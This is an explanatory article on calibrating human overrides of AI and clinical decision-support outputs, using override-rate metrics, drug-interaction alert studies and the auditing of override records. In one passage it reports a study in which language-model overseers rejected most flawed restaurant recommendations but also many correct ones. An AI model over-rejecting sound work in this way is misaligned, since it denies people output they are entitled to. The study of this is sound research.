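# When human overseers should overrule an AI system, and how override records can be audited

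## What it means to overrule an AI system and when it is the right choice

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions but let a person make the final choice. A doctor sees a warning that two drugs may interact and prescribes them anyway. A judge sees a risk score that favours detention but releases the defendant. A programmer refuses to run a command proposed by a coding agent (a program that writes and runs software with little supervision). Each has overruled the system, which means rejecting, reversing or changing what it recommended or proposed to do.

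*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring a system and intervening when something looks wrong. Overriding the system is one way to intervene. Others include halting it, passing the case to someone else and retraining the model. In its most demanding form, they argue, oversight should reduce the risks that human intervention creates as well as the risks from the AI. A doctor who rejects a sound warning can hurt a patient, just as one who follows a bad recommendation can. The power to override is therefore useful only if people use it on the right outputs.

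### Four results and two rates

An output is right or wrong, and the person accepts it or overrides it, which gives four possible results. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four in an experiment with 240 people who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant looked at 16 real listings from a German website and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high, with a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1 on the screen. Three car experts had settled the correct answer for every listing beforehand. The researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them. The four results came out as follows, as shares of all decisions:

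| | AI right (75%) | AI wrong (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Person overrides | 20.8% | 9.7% |

Two rates summarise such a table. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that people override, here 9.7 out of 25, or 39%. The false-override rate is the share of its correct outputs that people override, here 20.8 out of 75, or 28%. An ideal overseer would score 100% and 0%, and someone who overrode at random would have two equal rates. The participants did somewhat better than random, but they reached the right answer only 64% of the time, whereas accepting every verdict would have made them right 75% of the time.

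Calculating these rates requires a standard for what counts as wrong. The car experiment relied on experts for this. In other settings, the standard may be what later happened to a patient, or it may be partly moral. For example, *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) includes both inaccurate and unfair outputs among those an overseer should detect.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A well-known psychological cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers test for it by giving experts wrong AI advice. Under-reliance has a well-known psychological cause in algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's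 advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The evidence for it comes from experiments and from company records of overridden forecasts.

### The decision rule

When should a person override? Let $p$ be the probability that this particular output is wrong, given everything the person knows about the case. Let $M$ be the cost of following a wrong output and $C$ the cost of rejecting a correct one. Following the system then has an expected cost of $pM$, and overriding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

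$$pM > (1-p)C, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+M}.$$

Calibrated oversight means overriding an AI system when following it would do more expected harm than overriding it, and following it otherwise. How likely an output must be to be wrong before overriding is the better choice depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two possible mistakes. If following a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%.

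The rule is an old one in medicine. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who is not. This is the same formula with $M$ in place of $B$ and $C$ in place of $H$. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to whether a donated kidney should be offered to patients in the normal order or out of order. Its threshold is $1/(1+\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the ratio between the harms of the two possible mistakes. The paper repeats its evaluation for seven values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 9, which lowers the threshold from 91% to 10%. The data cannot determine which value is correct, so someone has to judge how bad each mistake is. A person who overrides the system without considering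 this still applies a threshold implicitly.

Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, with $M = 9$ and $C = 1$, so the threshold is 10%. With no further information, the person should follow the system, because 5% is below 10%. Now suppose a warning sign, such as an input that looks out of date, accompanies 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 2,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and 60 of those have the sign. The other 1,900 are correct, and 95 of those have it. The probability that an output with the sign is wrong is therefore 60/155, or about 39%.

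The system is wrong in 60 of the 155 cases, or about 39%. That is well above the 10% threshold, so the person should override all 155, even though 95 of those overrides will reject a correct output. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false override, overriding every case gives a loss of 95, while following the system gives a loss of 60 × 9 = 540. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the person should follow the system despite the sign, for a loss of 60 rather than 95. It would therefore be a mistake to grade overseers by the share of their overrides that turn out to have been justified, because a low share may reflect either bad judgement or sensible caution where errors do serious harm. In the car experiment, for instance, false overrides outnumbered caught errors by about 2.1 to 1. That lowered accuracy, but the same overrides would have been worth making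 if each missed error had been more than 2.1 times as bad as each false override.

The result in this example also depends heavily on the system's error rate. The sign is 12 times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones. If that ratio stays the same but the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the probability of error given the sign falls to about 11%, barely over the threshold. At an error rate of 0.5%, it is under 6%, and the sign no longer justifies an override. Override habits that people formed on an older version of a system can therefore become wrong when the system improves, even if their judgement is as good as before.

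A person's disagreement with an AI system is evidence that the system is wrong, though often weaker evidence than it feels. If the AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and the person 70%, with independent errors, the AI is wrong in only about 21% of their disagreements. The person should therefore defer if wrongly overriding and wrongly deferring are equally bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. When the AI is more accurate than the person, taking more of its advice raises accuracy, and this can hold even for people who are poor at telling good advice from bad. When the person is more accurate, taking more advice can do harm. These results concern accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. At $M = 9$ and $C = 1$, a 21% chance of error would be ample reason to override.

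The simple rule leaves out some things that matter in practice.

- **The replacement may be wrong too.** In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer automatically yields the right one. With many possible answers it doesn't. If the person's own answer is right only half the time when the system's is wrong, and a wrong replacement costs as much as a wrong output, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to about 18%.
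- **The person may be able to check first.** Pauker and Kassirer dealt with this in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where the doctor can also order a test. They derived two thresholds: withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. For an overseer, a check is worth most when $p$ is close to the override threshold, since that is where the choice is hardest to get right without it. In the example, a perfect check on an output without the warning sign is worth at most about 0.2, a fifth of the cost of one false override. Checking everything would be a waste unless checks were very cheap.
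- **The overseer's own costs may differ from everyone else's.** *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who can keep an initial answer or switch to the AI's. To maximise accuracy, the worker should switch whenever confidence in the initial answer is below the AI's accuracy. If the worker pays a penalty for visibly relying on AI, the cutoff moves. Say the AI is right 80% of the time and the penalty is worth ten percentage points of accuracy. Then a worker who is 75% sure will keep the initial answer, although switching would be more accurate. A reward for using AI pushes the cutoff the other way, and people then accept advice they have good reason to doubt.

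The hardest part is usually estimating $p$, because people mostly have an impression that this case is different rather than a clear warning sign with known frequencies. The value of their overrides depends on how often that impression is correct.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gave the classic account of when a case really is different. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The forecaster would be right to overrule the formula, because the injury is easy to verify, almost settles the question, and is so rare that no one would have thought to include it in the formula. In the decision rule, the injury raises $p$ from 10% to nearly 100%, which is above the threshold for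 almost any costs.

A broken leg is an extreme example of private information, meaning facts about a case that the person has and the system lacks. Private information is the best reason for keeping a person in charge of a system that is more accurate than the person on average. Meehl warned that people think they have found such exceptions far too often. They notice something unusual, treat it as decisive, and depart from a formula they would have done better to follow.

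*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) recounts how Robyn Dawes and his psychology colleagues at Oregon wanted to use a formula based on grades and test scores to screen out weak graduate applicants before the admissions committee read their files. Dawes told the committee that the screen was in force, but secretly let through any applicant below the cutoff who seemed to have a strength that grades and scores did not capture. The committee members didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. The applicants' strengths were real, but comparable strengths were about as common among applicants above the cutoff, so they were no reason to depart from the formula.

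Expertise can make people more likely to overrule a model when they shouldn't. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to pick past winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award. Participants were told, correctly, that among the candidates the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less, and both groups scored lower than they would have by always following it. Dawes and colleagues also report that when researchers showed people a model's output and invited them to improve on it, the result was worse than the model alone. They stress that this had been tested in only a small number of settings, and a rule about baseball standings is very different from a modern AI system. But the mechanism does not depend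 on the technology, because an expert knows more facts and so has more chances to mistake one of them for a rare exception that justifies overruling the system.

Human judgement compares better with a model's when the person has facts that the model lacks. Dawes and colleagues separate comparisons in which the person and the formula had the same data from those in which the person had more. With the same data, the formula always did better. The cases where the person did better came mostly from medicine, where the doctor had examined the patient. In one study, a critical care specialist who had seen the patient and taken a history predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a severity score for intensive-care patients. But having more information does not guarantee better predictions. Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania met each prisoner and had the prisoner's record, yet none of their ratings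 predicted how parolees behaved over the following year (the largest correlation was 0.06). A formula using three facts from the record had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak. A person's advantage may also be temporary, because designers can add the missing facts to the model. APACHE-III, a later version of the intensive-care score, predicted outcomes better than such specialists did.

More recent work has made the broken-leg argument testable. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) observes that people often have information that is missing from an algorithm's data, and that when they do, no algorithm trained on that data can make them redundant. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes testing whether a physician can distinguish between patients whose imaging data are identical, since an algorithm must treat those patients alike.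 If the physician can, they are contributing something, even if the algorithm is more accurate overall. In the paper's experiments, people did not beat the algorithms on average, but they did in particular groups of cases, which the researchers could identify in advance. This seems to me the most useful refinement of Meehl's position, because it replaces a general appeal to expert intuition with a way to test in which kinds of cases a particular person's departures from the system help.

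### Why an override rate alone is poor evidence

The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that people override, is the easiest measure to compute from override records. A very low rate is not reliable evidence of rubber-stamping (accepting outputs without examining them), nor is a moderate rate reliable evidence of healthy scrutiny.

Two reviewers can have the same override rate but catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose each sees 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and overrides 50, a rate of 5%. One reads carefully and catches 40 of the errors, while the other picks outputs at random and can expect to catch two or three.

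| | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Catch rate | False-override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 40 | 10 | 80% | 1% | 98% |
| Random reviewer (on average) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 5% | 5% | 90.5% |
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 95% |

When a system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers override 5% of its outputs, final accuracy can be anywhere from 90% to 100%. A reviewer who overrides at random is worse than no reviewer, even when a missed error counts as nine times as bad as a false override. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example with a less accurate system: if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33% to 100%. These accuracy figures assume that overriding a wrong output corrects it.

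The two reviewers differ in their ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, distinguishes this ability, called sensitivity, from the general readiness to raise an alarm, called the criterion. Langer and colleagues apply the distinction to human oversight. The standard measure of sensitivity is $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the catch rate, $F$ is the false-override rate and $z$ converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. The careful reviewer has a $d'$ of about 3.1 and the random reviewer has a $d'$ of zero. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs, with no gain in sensitivity.

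The car experiment shows why this matters for judging a change in design. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. Participants with the fuller display overrode the AI less often (26% against 35%) and were more accurate (67% against 62%). They also had a lower catch rate (35% against 44%), though that last difference could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people with the fuller display agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. This raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. Taking the figures at face value, the plain display would have been better if a missed error did more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a false override.

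A high catch rate can mislead an auditor, because an overseer that rejects nearly everything will also catch nearly every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of another AI's restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The overseers rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations on average. But one of them also rejected 58% of the correct ones, and 96% when the recommendation came with a long account of the checks behind it. These overseers were AI models, and they were always shown the evidence against each planted error, so the results don't indicate how well people would do.

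Computing both rates requires knowing which outputs were wrong, including the ones people accepted. Experimenters know this because they choose the cases. An ordinary override record shows which outputs people rejected, but often not whether they were right to reject them.

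## Drug-interaction alerts: how often doctors override them and with what results

Hospital software has warned doctors about dangerous prescriptions for more than two decades. Doctors override a warning when they dismiss it and go ahead with the prescription, and researchers have reviewed patients' charts to judge whether those overrides were right. Overriding an accurate alert can be right, because the doctor may already know about the danger and have good reason to accept it.

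### How an alert fires

Before accepting a doctor's prescription, the software checks a database for interactions between the new drug and each drug the patient already takes. If the database lists a pair as dangerous, an alert window opens, often as the doctor signs the order. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* describes a hospital where only pairs in the highest risk category interrupt the doctor, who then clicks "continue" or "cancel". Similar checks cover allergies, doses, duplicate drugs and kidney function.

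Most of these systems apply fixed rules that people wrote, and they do not learn from data. The rules use only a few facts about each patient, so doctors often know relevant facts that the rules leave out. At one Boston hospital, for instance, alerts warned against prescribing two blood thinners together when the doctor was replacing one with the other, because the old order was still active in the software.

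Alert systems are starting to use machine learning, but they still produce many alerts that aren't clinically useful. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) reports a test of one such system at a hospital, where evaluators judged 309 of its 310 alerts technically correct but only 82 clinically useful.

### How often doctors override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts of all kinds and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. Two later reviews covered only drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 95%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing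 Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) covered 44 studies and found a pooled rate of about 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

These averages combine very different override rates. In the 2024 analysis, an estimated 100% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. A hospital can't treat 80% or 90% as a normal rate for judging its own doctors, because the rate depends so heavily on which alerts the hospital shows. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covers primary care practices where many unimportant interaction alerts had already been removed. Doctors there accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. Rates also differ widely between alert types within the same setting. In one set of intensive care units in Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 97% of alerts about kidney function,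 92% of interaction alerts and 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients.

### When an override counts as appropriate

To judge whether an override was justified, reviewers (mostly pharmacists and doctors) usually read the patient's chart and apply criteria they agreed on beforehand. They check, for example, whether the patient had taken the same drug combination safely before, or whether guidelines allow it with monitoring. According to Poly and colleagues, they also consider the doctor's recorded reason, which may be unreliable.

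The results are all over the place. Poly and colleagues give the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate as 0% to 95% in their summary, although the highest figure in their own table is 84%. These are some of the entries in that table:

| Overrides of interaction alerts | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Intensive care, 2016, only those labelled "Inaccurate warning" | 0% |
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 | 12% |
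| Hospital inpatients, 2009–2012 | 62% |
| Primary care, 2009–2011 | 68% |
| Academic hospital, 2014 | 75% |
| Intensive care, 2016–2017 | 82% |
| Intensive care, 2009–2011 | 84% |

The 0% comes from a tiny, unusual sample and a strict rule for judging overrides. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined alerts that intensive-care staff had overridden, choosing "Inaccurate warning" from a list of reasons. Staff chose that reason for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, and just 15 of those in the study concerned interactions. The reviewers counted an override as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at any risk of the harm in the warning, however rare that harm was. Almost no interaction alert is inaccurate by that standard, so a result of 0% was almost inevitable.

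Most of those 15 alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram. A long QT interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The intensive-care study with the 82% figure also dealt mainly with QT alerts, in overlapping months and apparently in the same six units. But its reviewers considered how long each patient's interval was to begin with, and they sampled overrides regardless of the reason the doctor had given. Much of the gap between 0% and 82% therefore reflects how the researchers chose and judged the cases rather than how well the doctors prescribed.

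The 68% in the primary care study comes from a sample of 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it applies to clinicians who override often and not to primary care in general.

Reviewers within a study tend to agree with each other. In Poly and colleagues' review, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This shows that two people can apply the same criteria consistently, but not that the criteria are right, since reviewers could agree closely using either a strict rule or a lenient one.

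Even where most overrides are appropriate, doctors may be dismissing most of the alerts that matter. In the intensive-care study, doctors overrode 92% of interaction alerts, and 82% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. Out of 1,000 such alerts, doctors would override 919, about 165 of them inappropriately, and accept 81. Even if all 81 accepted alerts were sound, doctors would have dismissed 165 of 246 sound alerts, a false-override rate of 67%. If some of the accepted alerts were needless, the rate would be higher. This is a rough figure because the researchers reviewed only selected kinds of interaction alert, and the calculation extends their result to all of them.

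An override also doesn't mean the doctor ignored the warning. According to the title of the QT study, the alerts led to monitoring but rarely to a change of treatment. A doctor who clicks "continue" and then orders an electrocardiogram has used the alert, though the click alone looks the same as one made by reflex.

### Harm after an override

In the intensive-care study, Adrian Wong and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston compared what happened to patients after appropriate and inappropriate overrides of five kinds of alert. Poly and colleagues report that the study found 16.5 adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. For interaction alerts alone, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0.

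One strength of the design was that the people who judged whether a patient had been harmed did not know whether the override had been rated appropriate. The team found 56 harmful events among the 1,636 overrides after which the patient received the drug, but in 52 of them something other than the drug could have been responsible. The most common event was a lengthened QT interval. The researchers counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an injury, although such a reading is a warning sign and many patients with one never develop a dangerous heart rhythm.

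Part of the sixfold gap may also come from how the researchers sorted the cases. They used the patient's starting QT interval as one criterion for calling an override inappropriate. A patient whose interval was already long was therefore more likely to end up in the inappropriate group, and also more likely to pass 500 milliseconds whatever the doctor prescribed. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, but not for the starting interval. In the single life-threatening event, the patient arrived with an interval of 535 milliseconds, received a new drug despite an alert, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The drug may have contributed, but the patient was already in danger on arrival.

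So the comparison shows that reviewers can use charts to identify a group of overrides that are more often followed by bad outcomes. It can't show how many of those outcomes the doctors would have prevented by heeding the alerts, because Wong's team compared overrides only with other overrides, not with similar patients whose doctors accepted the same alerts. The team may also have undercounted harm, since it looked only during the hospital stay. One common alert concerned simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle when other drugs slow its breakdown, and that damage usually takes longer to appear than an intensive care stay lasts.

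*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) found 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides of dose alerts and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. An earlier study by the same group covered more than 47,000 overrides. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, most overrides were appropriate and harmless, and the researchers identified seven adverse events in their sample. Evidence on harm remains limited, since only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes.

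### A trial that made overriding difficult

If doctors dismiss valid warnings, a hospital could make the warnings harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, starting in August 2006. They chose a drug combination whose danger is undisputed. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

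*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the alert worked. When a clinician in the intervention group ordered one of the drugs for a patient on the other, the clinician saw a window stating that the order could not go through. The clinician could cancel the other drug, or phone the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The call was unnecessary only if the clinician entered that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which happened for just seven alerts. Because users cannot dismiss a full hard stop on their own, the researchers called this alert a "nearly" hard stop. In the control group, a pharmacist instead phoned clinicians about the risk, which was already the hospital's normal practice.

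The trial randomised 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, and analysed 1,971. The desired response, defined as not reordering the drug within ten minutes, occurred in 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2%) and in 20 of 148 comparable cases in the control group (13.5%). The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

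The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early, in February 2007, after the researchers found four patients in the intervention group whose treatment had been delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board had hesitated to approve the study because it thought the alert was so sure to work that withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

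Accounts differ on whether the four patients were harmed, partly because of Strom's own remarks. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes him as saying that the alert "actually hurt people", and in HealthExec's *AIM Feature* he speaks of an intervention that "later caused harm". But Penn Medicine, the university's own health system, said in its press release that none of the four was harmed. Strom and Schinnar give the most specific account, reporting that a review of the four patients' records found no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused. The best reading is that missing needed treatment put the four patients at risk, but that nobody found a resulting injury.

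The risk was still a good reason for concern. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports an editorial by David Bates, a patient-safety researcher in Boston. Bates pointed out that this antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections, and argued that going without it was more dangerous for the patients who needed it than the interaction. Strom said the delays probably happened because clinicians got distracted halfway through the order and never made the phone call.

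At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses. The hard stop produced about 85 more than that, but also four treatment failures, or roughly 21 extra desired responses for each failure. On this crude count, the alert was worth having only if a treatment failure did less than 21 times as much harm as letting one of those orders through. The count makes the alert look somewhat too good, because the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, and four out of 52 is one in 13. The desired response is also a poor measure of a good decision, because it counted as a success even when a doctor gave up on a drug that the patient needed. Nobody measured how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar concede that it's unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

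*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, and almost all of them reported better prescribing. But the Philadelphia trial shows that an alert strong enough to change what clinicians do can also block justified orders. Clinicians reordered the drug in 42.8% of cases with the hard stop, compared with 86.5% in the control group, but the hard stop also delayed some orders that patients needed. Strom concluded that hospitals should reserve hard stops for cases with no legitimate exception, such as giving a pregnant woman the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes birth defects.

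### Three levels of force

A hospital can also vary how hard an alert is to override according to what it concerns. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a rule-based system of this kind at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024, it flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions, just under 5% of the total. Each flag belonged to one of three levels:

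| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or record a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The table doesn't show that hospitals should make more alerts mandatory. The figure for mandatory alerts was almost bound to be high, because the rules did not let a doctor issue the prescription unchanged. The hospital also assigned levels according to what each flag was about. Flags about the reason for prescribing a drug were mostly reminders and flags about doses were mostly warnings, so the gap between 1% and 54% partly reflects this difference in content. Most flags concerned doses, quantities and reasons for prescribing, and few of these problems resemble a dangerous interaction.

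More importantly, Tang and colleagues did not check whether the flags were right or what happened to the patients. A prescription that the system stopped counts as a success in their figures even if the patient needed the drug. The treatment failures that ended the Philadelphia trial would not have shown up as failures in such data, and might have been counted as successes.

Pharmacists' reviews give one indication of how often the doctors' overrides were justified. At the warning level, if the doctor had recorded a reason for the prescription, the software sent it to a pharmacist if one was online. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through. Pharmacists reached a decision on 1,089 prescriptions and approved 868 of them, or 80%. That is close to the share of overrides that Wong's reviewers in Boston found appropriate, though 30 seconds is not much time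 to find a problem.

The Shanghai study also describes an error that no override record would reveal. The dose of an allergy nasal spray is one spray per nostril for children aged 3 to 11 and two for adults. The ordering software filled in "2" by default, meaning two sprays per nostril, but the alert rules treated that number as the total for both nostrils, which would be correct for a child. Doctors who left the default in place therefore prescribed children twice the recommended dose, and no alert fired, so they had no warning to accept or dismiss. The system flagged two to four prescriptions of the spray a month until pharmacists noticed the mismatch and corrected the rule in April 2024, and it flagged 3,022 in May.

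### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people stop paying proper attention to alerts because there are too many, or too many irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms could lead doctors to click past alerts out of habit, including the occasional one that matters.

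Alert fatigue is a plausible idea, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition that would let a researcher decide whether fatigue was present. They found one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found no consistent measure in their review.

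A high override rate doesn't show that doctors are dismissing alerts out of habit, because attentive doctors also dismiss useless alerts. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates between alert types. If doctors were dismissing everything out of habit, they would override all types at similar rates. But in the outpatient study with the 12% figure, they overrode 60% of interaction alerts and 85% of alerts that suggested a different drug from the hospital's approved list. The interaction overrides were still much less likely to be appropriate. Doctors may have been reading the interaction alerts but underestimating the danger. In that case, stating the severity more clearly might help more than showing fewer alerts.

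Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, measured against an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes such as workload. This seems better than the alternative definitions because it distinguishes a doctor who has stopped paying attention from one who faces bad alerts from the start. Nobody has validated it yet, and applying it takes a lot of work because someone has to judge repeatedly whether responses were appropriate. Researchers in the Philadelphia trial saw a decline of roughly this kind after the third month, but they tracked only whether clinicians reordered the drug, so the clinicians could have been tiring of the alert or could have learned when to phone the pharmacy.

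Doctors' own reports of alert fatigue can be a misleading guide to alert quality. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, some clinicians reported less fatigue from poor alerts than from better ones because they had stopped relying on the poor ones.

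## Hospital override records: what they reveal and what they get wrong

When a doctor dismisses an alert, the software typically stores the alert, who dismissed it and when. Many systems also store a reason picked from a menu, and some store a typed comment. US certification rules for medical-record software have set a minimum record for many kinds of alert. *Decision support interventions* (2025), from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, lists the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any feedback the user gave. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) adds that the possible actions will probably depend on the intervention's purpose, so two hospitals may not mean the same thing by an override. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since removed or revised some of the programme's requirements, so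 the list may have changed.

Nothing on that list shows whether the alert was right, what the doctor did next or what happened to the patient. Auditors judging whether an override was sound therefore tend to rely on the stated reason.

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) describes why hospitals collect doctors' reasons for overriding alerts. A recorded reason can show later, for example in a malpractice case, that the doctor knew about the danger. The pharmacist can see from it that the doctor has considered the interaction, and having to give a reason may make the doctor think twice. Hospitals can also use the reasons to find alerts that need improving. These purposes can conflict, since a doctor worried about a lawsuit may choose whichever reason sounds most careful.

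### Promises that doctors did not keep

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Sarah Slight and colleagues compared doctors' stated reasons for overriding drug interaction alerts with patients' charts. Doctors in the Boston primary care practices had to choose one of five reasons for each override, and they most often chose "will monitor as recommended." For overrides already judged appropriate, a pharmacist checked the charts for evidence supporting the stated reason. Monitoring counted as done if the doctor ordered the relevant test within a set period, such as three days for methotrexate or three weeks for the clotting test that patients on warfarin need.

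| Stated reason | Appropriate overrides | Supported by the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | 70 (88%) |

Doctors were more reliable about the past than about the future. A patient either has or hasn't taken two drugs together before, whereas a promise to monitor depends on someone remembering to order a test. (The abstract can be read as saying that none of the 78 claims of tolerance had support, but the results section reports that 63 did.)

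The last row suggests that a missing reason isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Doctors who chose "other" and typed nothing usually had a possible reason in their notes, most often that they had prescribed the same two drugs together before. The standard for this row was looser because any plausible reason counted, so the 88% doesn't mean these doctors were more conscientious than those who promised to monitor.

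These broken promises also make the overrides look worse. Reviewers rated 68% of them appropriate, but the desired action followed in only 43%. Staff physicians followed through on about 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with about 75% for other prescribers. Because the study sampled only the heaviest overriders, more typical doctors may follow through more reliably.

Doctors at other hospitals also often justify overrides by promising to act. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), 33% of overrides came with a promise to monitor the patient and another 27% with a promise to adjust the dose. At the ten US sites that Wright and colleagues studied, "will monitor or take precautions" made up 40% of all reasons given. At almost all of these sites, choosing that reason only recorded an intention, and the doctor had to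 order any test separately. Wright and colleagues recommend letting doctors order the test from the alert window. The record would then include an order that an auditor could verify.

### Menus without the right answer

Some menus make it almost impossible to give an informative reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. The software required doctors to choose from a menu, but 37.7% of the time they chose the option "No Overridden Reason Selected". In another 43.4% of cases they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. The other options, which included "Physician Clinical Judgement" and "Physician Addressed", didn't name a fact about the patient either.

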